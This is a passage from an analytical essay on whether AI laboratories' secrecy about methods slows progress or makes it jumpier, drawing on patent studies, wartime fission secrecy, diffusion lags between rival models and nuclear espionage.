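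The period these studies cover largely misses the strongest recent candidate for a large idea, which is training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that is a little over a year and a half of ordinary scaling. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) presents this as a sign that real changes in algorithms are starting to count for more, after a period in which developers mostly scaled up models and data. The idea of using reinforcement learning had been around for years, and the paper adds that it began to work partly because language models had become good enough to get some answers right by chance, which gave the training something to reward.

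All of these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The usual figure is threefold a year, but Patel and Han quote a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for it.

A better estimate wouldn't settle the dispute with Byrnes, because every model in these studies comes from one family of methods, which he expects to be replaced. The data can show how uneven progress has been within that family but can't rule out a jump from outside it. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models have had a long run of gains because they depend on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system wouldn't share that dependence. This may be true, but his case still relies on the argument from the cortex, which no measurements yet support.

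An idea whose advantage grows with computing power, as the transformer's did, may look modest in a small experiment, and it could even make a small model worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that researchers may not recognise such an idea until they have tested it with a lot of computing power. In Bostrom's example, a lone researcher has the same chance per year of finding the last idea as anyone else. If the paper is right, that researcher would instead be at a serious disadvantage against a laboratory with a large cluster. Most laboratories with large clusters have stopped publishing, so outsiders might see neither the discovery nor an earlier small-scale result that hinted at it.

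## Whether withholding ideas slows the field

Bostrom's model of missing ideas compares a lone researcher with a group whose members tell one another everything. The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much longer a whole field takes when nobody shares. Take ten researchers, each of whom hits on any given idea about once a century. The table shows how many years pass before there is an even chance that somebody has every idea an invention needs:

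| Ideas needed | Ten researchers who share | Ten researchers who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 12 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 87 years |

When only one idea is missing, secrecy doesn't delay the breakthrough, because the first person to find the idea can use it alone, though the other nine may waste years rediscovering it. When five are missing, secrecy makes the wait more than four times as long, because different people hold different ideas and nobody puts them together.

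The 87 years are an extreme case, because AI laboratories employ hundreds of people who talk to one another, and they all read the public literature. On the other hand, the model treats each discovery as a random hit, which understates the waste from duplicated work. Researchers also make progress by ruling things out, and under secrecy several laboratories may pay for the same failed training run.

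A 1999 law that made US patents public about a year and a half earlier gives some evidence on both duplication and combination. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared the affected patents with their European "twins", which the law didn't affect. After the change, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Overlap rose between patents that were distant but related, which suggests that inventors were combining more ideas from neighbouring fields. Overlap fell between very similar patents, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests less duplicated research.

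### How secrecy can pay for research

The table also assumes that the ten researchers work equally hard whether or not they can keep their findings secret, which may not be true in a commercial field. Once an idea is public, rivals can use it without having paid for the research, so a company that expects to publish everything has less reason to look for new ideas. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s have likewise argued that some monopoly profit, though wasteful at the time, pays for later inventions.

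Bostrom accepts the argument but points out that some incentives would remain even if everyone published. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. Doing original research keeps a company's staff skilled enough to understand other people's research. Many of the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A company may also own something that a new idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to reach its own hard-to-reach deposits. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a large computing cluster. Birch, the larger of the two hypothetical laboratories, could publish its new method and still profit from it, while Alder would mostly help Birch by publishing.

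Bostrom thinks the effect of openness on the speed of progress depends on whether all developers are pushed towards it or only one chooses it. If a law or professional norm pushed all developers towards openness, ideas would spread faster but all developers would expect less profit, and he finds the net effect on speed ambiguous. If a single laboratory publishes more than is good for its business, its rivals get its ideas and keep their own incentives. He thinks this would probably speed up progress, at least when the laboratory shares theory and better research methods rather than products that compete with commercial ones. He cites an exception, an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist's free inventions can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

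If one laboratory withholds its ideas, the field probably slows, but the effect of all laboratories doing so is unclear. The last ten years look more like the second case, even though each company made its own decision.

Bostrom also expected small increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress, partly because so much work was already public. He was writing in 2016, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. The withdrawal from openness since then is a much larger change than the ones he was considering, so his estimate is little help in judging its effect.

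The evidence on investment is thinner than the evidence on the spread of ideas. *When Does Patent Protection Spur Cumulative Research Within Firms?* covers publicly traded American companies that did research between 1990 and 2015. It reports that firms did less follow-on research after losing some protection for a patent, and that small firms cut back the most. Exclusivity therefore does seem to encourage research, but earlier disclosure needn't discourage it. In a working-paper version of their study, Hegde and colleagues found that firms more exposed to long patent delays raised their research spending by 4% after the 1999 act.

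Those firms disclosed earlier but could still get a patent. An AI developer that publishes a training method usually loses exclusivity as well as secrecy, because patents protect algorithms poorly. The 4% therefore can't show how AI investment would respond if the laboratories went back to publishing. I know of no measurement that could, so whether investment would rise or fall remains a matter of judgement.

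### The case for keeping quiet

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, stopped publishing most of its research. It would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares explained why in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018).

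One reason was that an idea meant to make AI safer might also make it more capable, and researchers can't easily tell in advance whether it will. Soares illustrates this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the rounding errors in a calculation can be. It makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. If MIRI's work turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing it might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Working out where an insight leads can take years, so Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

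The other main reason was MIRI's own pace. Its researchers reported that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They found they could think more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. They also saved the time they would have spent explaining half-finished work to outsiders. Soares expected the policy to make MIRI's research significantly faster overall. Secrecy can therefore speed up the group that practises it while slowing everyone else.

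Soares admitted that withholding results had substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outside, and other safety researchers would lose the use of its results. The longer MIRI waited, the more likely it was that somebody else would duplicate the work. Soares wrote that not sharing would feel like a much greater loss if the rest of the world were as concerned about MIRI's questions as MIRI was, but he saw little sign of that. For example, machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

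The argument leaves out overhang, the build-up of computing power that a new idea could suddenly put to use. Soares thought MIRI's ideas would matter less to AI capabilities if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, so his worry applies mainly to a future in which progress is slow and new ideas are scarce. In that future, the overhang has the longest time to grow before a withheld idea gets out. The delay may still be worthwhile, despite this risk, if researchers use it to make the idea safe.

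Outsiders have had little evidence of whether the expected speed-up came, since the work stayed private. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes MIRI's later move towards policy and outreach.

### The case for sharing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took nearly the opposite position in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). ARC Evals, a team testing language models for dangerous abilities, had to decide how much to publish. Christiano argued for publishing test results, descriptions of what models do well and badly, and some details of how to build *agents*, which are language models set up to carry out a task in many steps. He accepted that this might attract investment and speed up AI development.

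His argument depends on overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a little extra effort could suddenly make existing models much more useful, a situation he called "dry tinder". Improving agents now uses up easy gains that investors would otherwise have rushed to collect later. This slows later progress, which makes up for some of the time lost now.

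Christiano put rough numbers on this. Suppose better agents speed up AI by one day today. He guessed that about half a day would come back later, and considered anything from nothing to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the systems that matter. The world loses one day now and gains half a day that is worth double:

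−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0.

The potential gains and losses roughly cancel out. If 0.9 days were regained, speeding up would gain the equivalent of 0.8 of a present-day day, and if none were regained, it would lose a full day. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about speeding up agents, and he advised people against doing it as a way to improve safety.

The half-day figure can't apply to every area of AI. Speeding up all of AI by one day brings powerful AI one day closer, so the average time given back across areas must be zero. Christiano thought software was probably above this average and computer chips were well below it, because neglected areas have the most room for a later rush of investment. By the same reasoning, agents would give back less time once companies were spending heavily on them.

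He also doubted that keeping ideas of this kind secret could delay them for long. Several people independently discovered that GPT-3 did better when it wrote out its reasoning in steps, within two months of the model's release in 2020, and staff at OpenAI had discussed the trick even earlier. The trick didn't spread at first because it didn't yet work very well and few people had access to GPT-3. If other people are about to find an idea, withholding it delays its discovery by a few months at most.

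Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. Sharing helps because developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing was probably good but doubted Christiano's view that agents were an especially safe kind of AI. The commenter expected developers to train models on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which would make the models' reasoning harder to follow. The later success of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning fits that forecast fairly well.

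MIRI and Christiano disagree in large part because they had different kinds of information in mind. MIRI was withholding basic theory that few others were looking for, while Christiano was discussing facts about existing models and tricks that many people would soon try. Neither argument settles what a laboratory should do with something like the transformer, which is more powerful than a trick for building agents and more likely to attract rivals than MIRI's theory.

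Together, the arguments imply that withholding an idea slows the field most when nobody else is close to finding it. Unfortunately, that is also when the most computing power can accumulate before the idea spreads.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Economists can rarely measure how secrecy affects invention, because they can't see the inventions that people hide. The Second World War is an exception. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, under threat of a fine or prison. It issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 of the patents filed during the war. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the orders at once.

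Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the mass cancellation to study the effects of secrecy by comparing inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods. A secrecy order on an invention from 1940 could last five years, while one on an invention from 1945 lasted a few months. Simply comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading, because officials picked out important inventions, which later patents cited more than average. For each year, Gross measured the gap between secret and public patents in the same technical class, then looked at how the gap changed over the war. As a further check, he used about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public. He excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after 1945.

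Long secrecy reduced later invention. Secret patents from 1940 stayed secret for longer than those from 1945. Among firms and inventors without a contract from the government's wartime research office, the 1945 patents were nearly 15% more likely than the 1940 ones to be cited at least once, relative to public patents of the same age. Patents that officials had considered making secret but left public showed no such pattern. Patent examiners added most citations in this period, so a citation is a sign that somebody later invented something closely related, but it doesn't prove that the later inventor had read the patent.

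Secrecy had no detectable effect for inventions by government contractors, possibly because contractors could get permission to share secret work with other trusted firms. If so, sharing within a closed circle can avoid some of the harm from secrecy, though competing AI developers have less reason to form such a circle.

The damage was mostly temporary. Patents kept secret for a short time were cited more than those kept secret for longer by inventions filed three or four years later, but this advantage then faded. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on work rather than forgotten ideas. Products were late too. He searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of those from ordinary patents.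 By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The effect on firms lasted longer, until at least 1960. A firm whose wartime patents in a field had all been secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with hardly any secret patents, allowing for their pre-war records. Small firms and those without government contracts retreated the most. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks a real cut in research is more likely, because large firms retreated less even though they could have switched to trade secrets more easily.

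This part of the study applies poorly to AI. The wartime firms couldn't patent their inventions and often couldn't sell them. A company like OpenAI chooses what to withhold and sells access to the resulting model, so secrecy protects its income. The missing generation of follow-on work is more relevant, because rivals can't build on a method they have never seen, no matter who hid it.

Even so, it is hard to say how much the orders slowed American technology as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy were growing quickly before and after the war. Gross suspects that the total effect was limited but has no clean comparison group to test this.

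### The attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, immediately saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction might spread through the uranium and power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and publish nothing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" (Weart 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean taking precautions in case there was one.

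Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, to say he might cable later with a proposal. By mid-March the teams in Paris and New York had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and then asked the journal to delay printing them. The French had received no cable and had already published in *Nature*.

Szilard's group kept trying, and on 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back while cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A Washington group also working on fission agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite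 his doubts.

Joliot refused. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, Smyth wrote that he apparently did so because of a single letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart, who had access to private papers and interviews, gives several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science. His team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everybody would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees. The French had also probably seen an American news report that wrongly described their result as a confirmation of earlier work in Washington. They also thought the Germans and Soviets would get the manuscripts anyway.

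On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that publication set off official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The paper probably brought these programmes forward by less than Weart's conclusion suggests, because fission was already public and several groups could have made the same measurement.

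Secrecy worked better the following year. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found by measurement that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it a suitable *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard objected, and George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to keep the result secret. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it.

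Weart says only that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution seems right, because a correct figure would have removed one obstacle for the Germans, but they would still have had to build a reactor and then a bomb. The secrecy also hurt the Allies. The French scientists who escaped to England were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

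By the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them, an arrangement in which the government took no part. The committee circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and planned to publish them later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

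Wartime secrecy in nuclear physics, which people who favour secrecy about AI sometimes cite, differed from AI secrecy in important ways. Szilard had to persuade a few dozen academics, most of whom feared the same enemy, and a handful of journals controlled what the field could read. AI developers are companies competing for customers, and they hide methods from one another as much as from any hostile state. The wartime physicists kept sharing results with one another, so they lost less through duplicated work than AI laboratories do. The carbon secret was also unusually effective because the Germans made a mistake that they didn't discover. An AI laboratory that wrongly abandons a method can usually try again more cheaply, unless the method's benefits appear only in a very large training run.

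### Slower progress can still come in larger steps

The patent studies and the fission case mostly concern speed. Evidence on whether secrecy makes progress less smooth is scarcer, but one experiment is useful. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a programming contest on a computational biology problem, with 733 subjects in matched groups (*Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, 2013). In some groups competitors could see one another's work in progress, and in others only at the end. *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes the result as a trade-off between giving people incentives and letting them reuse each other's work.

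When competitors could see work in progress, performance rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the best score, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues experiments on innovation policy. When they couldn't, the pattern was less stable. More people entered, worked harder and tried a greater variety of approaches, but they spent much of their effort on weaker ones. Innovation Growth Lab suggests that early disclosure is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and late disclosure when nobody has one.

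If this holds for AI, secrecy slows the refinement of today's language models. But it could also make a large advance more likely, because laboratories that can't copy one another may explore more widely and discover a different kind of system. However, a short contest for $18,000 in prizes is weak evidence about an industry, and the leading laboratories have so far kept using transformers despite their secrecy.

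The wartime patents also show how suddenly ideas can spread when many secrets come out together. Gross tracked words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents became no more common in other patents, or in books, than words from public ones. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed high for at least ten years. Inventors had made these discoveries gradually over the war, but everyone else learned of them almost at once. In the terms used for AI, this was a disclosure jump, and it required no sudden advance in the technology.

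Secrecy can also produce a frontier jump if it keeps apart ideas that are useful only in combination. In the example of the ten silent researchers and five missing ideas, there is an even chance that the group together holds all five ideas after 20 years, but no single researcher is likely to have all five for decades after that. If two or three of them then joined the same company, they might be able to build the invention straight away, using the computing power that had accumulated in the meantime.

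## How long a breakthrough stays secret, and what happens when it gets out

Hiring can bring together ideas that laboratories have kept apart. Rivals can also discover a method independently, work it out from hints, train on the output of a model that uses it, or steal it. The *diffusion lag* is the time from one developer's first use of a method until rivals use it. If the lag is short, secrecy has little effect. A longer lag allows more time for private methods and computing power to build up, and a rival then gains more when it catches up.

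### How methods get out

Laboratories can rediscover a breakthrough independently, without a leak. They read the same literature, use similar chips and run into the same obstacles, so they may find the same thing at about the same time, as happened with step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3. Keeping a technique secret can't stop others from having the same idea, although it does hide the intermediate results that might have led them to it.

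People who change employers take their knowledge of methods with them. Several of the researchers who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, already knowing how the model worked. A company can forbid former staff to take documents or reveal trade secrets, but it can't make them forget which approaches failed. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. A company can limit what departing staff know by telling each employee less, but that probably slows its research.

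Developers also publish hints. OpenAI kept the training method of its reasoning model o1 secret, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to make good use of its *chain of thought*. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and the chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Rivals therefore learned which general approach to try, but not how to carry it out. Strict secrecy about techniques would prevent such hints, but companies like to explain to customers and recruits why a product is better.

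Through *distillation*, a developer can copy a rival's capability without learning the method behind it. The developer puts a large number of questions to the rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Keeping the technique secret doesn't prevent this, because the answers are what the rival sells. OpenAI limited what others could copy from o1 by hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's explanation, which lists competitive advantage among its reasons. To prevent distillation completely, a developer would have to keep the model in-house.

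Spies, bribed employees or hackers can steal a technique. Keeping it secret doesn't prevent theft, and may encourage it by making the technique more valuable to steal. Preventing theft requires vetting staff and good computer security. A description of an algorithm is much easier to smuggle out than the weights of a large model.

A secret ends as soon as any one of these routes succeeds. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a constant chance of success per unit of time. If the routes succeed at rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on per year, a rival's total rate is

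λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …,

and its average wait is 1/λ years. Suppose that each of the five routes would take two years on average if it were the only one. Each rate is then 0.5, the total is 2.5, and the secret lasts 0.4 years on average, or about five months. A laboratory that closes two of the five routes completely extends this only to eight months. It gains much more if the routes it closes are the fast ones.

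The rates also depend on how hard rivals try. In Commey's model, rivals try harder when access is worth more to them, so the most valuable secrets should get out soonest, other things being equal.

### How long rivals have taken

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier used public sources and conversations with about 30 experts to trace how similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, released a roughly equal model, OPT-175B, after 23 months.

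Neither figure measures how long a secret lasted, because OpenAI had described GPT-3's design and training in a paper. The main obstacle for most developers was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of experienced engineers. Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, cost about $49 million, and that Meta's replication cost about $6 million two years later. The published details seem to have helped other developers significantly. EleutherAI, an independent research group, saved about a month by copying OpenAI's training settings instead of searching for its own, and Cottier credits public insights and open-source software with making GPT-3 easier to replicate by 2022. Few developers tried to copy GPT-3 exactly. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, the main route to such a model until May 2022 was incremental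 research, in which developers made small changes to existing methods and trained their own models.

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it (formulas that predict how much a model improves with size and computing power), another developer would have discovered one or the other in about six months. His 90% confidence interval runs from one month to 18. A rival that found only the scaling laws would still have had to build the model, so the full delay might have been a year or more.

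Gopher also shows how publication dates can mislead outsiders about the lag between developers. DeepMind had the model by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published, but didn't publish it until December 2021, so the two papers came out 19 months apart. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had also delayed its own paper by about four months, which makes the lag at least 11 months from when OpenAI could have published.

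The interval between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 comes closer to testing how long a technique stays secret. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek also published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's researchers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, they trained it on a selection of its own answers, together with material that didn't involve reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning aimed to make it more helpful, less harmful and better at reasoning. Once this was published, any laboratory with enough computing power could try the method, whatever OpenAI withheld.

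The 130 days are the time between the two releases. OpenAI must have had its method before it had a product, and DeepSeek presumably had a working version before January, so the method could have taken more or less time than that to spread. Knowing a workable method didn't close the gap in capability. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that 11 months after o1's release, open models still hadn't matched it on the tasks compared.

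More recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison on an index that combines many tests, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

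| Measurement | Tests | Open-weight models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Longer cybersecurity exercises | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
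| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. AISI's two figures are for the same model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and the larger gap on private benchmarks could mean that some developers tune their models to the public ones. The gap also depends on the developer. Raschka puts the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

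### Why a gap in scores is not the lifetime of a secret

Alder, the smaller of the two invented laboratories, used a secret method to reach a score of 1,000 while Birch stayed at 400. Suppose Alder's cluster then stays the same size while Birch's grows fourfold a year. Birch reaches 1,000 after about eight months, so a benchmark would show it was eight months behind. But Birch still doesn't know Alder's method, and learning it that day would raise its score from 1,000 to 10,000.

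The gap between developers can also persist after the secret is out. After OpenAI published how it had built GPT-3, almost two years passed before Meta released a model as good. A developer that knows exactly what to do may still remain behind for years if it has too few chips.

Release dates also distort the figures. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer than the measured one. Benchmark comparisons also don't measure what closed developers learn from one another. For example, a former OpenAI employee could take a method to Google long before any open-weight developer had it.

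A gap of three to seven months is therefore compatible with some secrets lasting a few weeks and others still being unknown outside the company. It is better evidence of how long a commercial advantage lasts, though even there a single number can be too reassuring. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

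### What happens when several secrets come out together

A *catch-up jump* is a sudden gain by a rival that obtains a withheld method and already has the computing power to use it. The jump can be very large if both sides have been withholding methods. Suppose two laboratories with equal, fixed computing power each find one method a year that doubles the efficiency of their algorithms. After five years, each has five methods, and all ten are different.

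| Time | Efficiency if both publish | Efficiency of each if both keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 |
| 3 years | 64 | 8 |
| 4 years | 256 | 16 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 32 |
| Both sets of methods leak | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If the two laboratories publish their methods, the world sees ten separate doublings over five years. Under secrecy, each laboratory makes only five doublings in private, then gains 32-fold at once when it adds the other's five methods to its own. Progress is slower for the first five years, but both laboratories end up at the level they would have reached with publication.

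This catch-up jump is also a frontier jump, because neither laboratory had all ten methods before. A laggard with no methods of its own would rise from 1 to 32 and only draw level. If only one set leaks, the laboratory that receives it reaches 1,024 while its rival stays at 32, so the jump is also a lead jump. The laboratory whose methods leaked might not find out until the other released a model.

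Real jumps would probably be smaller. Laboratories working on similar problems often make some of the same discoveries, and if three of the five methods were common to both, each would gain only fourfold from the leak. The effects of improvements also overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with refinements to the transformer. And a laboratory usually has to train a new model before it benefits, which takes weeks or months.

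On average, the number of methods a laboratory has to itself equals the number it finds per year multiplied by the diffusion lag, the number of years each one stays secret. At one method a year and a lag of four months, that is a third of a method, so a leak would usually reveal one doubling at most. With a lag of five years, it would reveal about five. Frequent small leaks therefore make a large catch-up jump less likely. The short gaps between open and closed models are somewhat reassuring, but only if rivals have been learning the leaders' methods rather than using more chips to make up for not having them.

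### Whom secrecy delays

The lag varies between groups. Commey's model concerns a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. A laboratory can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with hardly any. While the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, and so can defenders, including the many small teams that maintain software. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

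The model assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, that the groups search independently, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. Commey chose the rates for illustration and didn't measure them: 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which gives the following results for one year:

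| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% |

At these rates, withholding delays the most dangerous attackers less than it delays defenders. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. For example, at a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after a year.

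Even when defenders wait longer, Commey's model doesn't imply that laboratories should release everything. Withholding is most effective against opportunistic attackers, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs, and each of the four policies was best in some of them. Keeping the AI model on the laboratory's servers was best in 18% of cases, but this share ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the inputs could vary, so the shares reflect the assumptions more than real-world conditions.

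Secrecy about ideas, like secrecy about weights, should delay some groups more than others. A rich laboratory can hire the inventor or run hundreds of experiments to find the method on its own. University groups and most outside safety researchers can do neither. Keeping a technique secret therefore probably delays a developer's strongest rivals less than it delays the people who might have found faults in the method.

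Opportunistic attackers matter less when ideas leak than when model weights do. Someone who downloads weights can use them immediately with suitable hardware, though getting that hardware can be a large obstacle. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3 model. Someone who reads about a new training method must still train a model, so publishing the method first helps those with big clusters, and helps casual users only when one of them releases a model built with it.

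Commey assumes that developers search independently, which is a poor assumption for ideas. When DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning models, every laboratory in the world could read it the same day. A disclosure like that can let many developers catch up suddenly at the same time, which cannot happen in Commey's model. The chance of rediscovery is also unlikely to stay constant, because a missing idea becomes easier to find as related work accumulates.

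### How the United States lost its atomic lead without knowing it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the episode might teach AI developers, recounts that Soviet intelligence received the design from two separate spies. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they also passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

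American officials didn't know how many atomic secrets they had lost. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved the Smyth Report, the official account of the project published days after Hiroshima. The report deliberately left out some information, but officials argued for years about whether it still revealed too much. Neither side knew at first how much spies had already told the Soviets about what it omitted. Groves's security staff had concentrated on preventing careless talk and hiding the project from Congress, and the FBI and army intelligence, which shared responsibility for catching spies, were hostile to each other. British and American investigators didn't identify Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies, until 1949.

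The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information, so spying would have saved them two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, though he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides mostly with Holloway, on the grounds that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems reasonable, although Holloway's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation.

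The stolen design also weakened the Western Allies' attempt to control uranium by buying up the world's high-grade ore. The Soviets' ore was poor, and extracting enough uranium-235 from it for a simpler bomb would have been slow and expensive, but the ore was good enough for making plutonium. Export controls on AI chips could fail in the same way if a rival obtained a method that needed far fewer chips.

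Even with the stolen bomb design, the Soviets needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. An AI laboratory that steals an algorithm may already own the data centre it needs, and it can test the algorithm on a small model within days, unless the benefit appears only at large scale. Theft could close a gap much faster in AI. But it would do little to help a developer catch up if the leader's advantage lay in chips, or in *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that researchers can't easily write down. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying will matter most if AI advances through a few abstract insights, which is also when an overhang is most dangerous.

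### Can security buy time for safety work?

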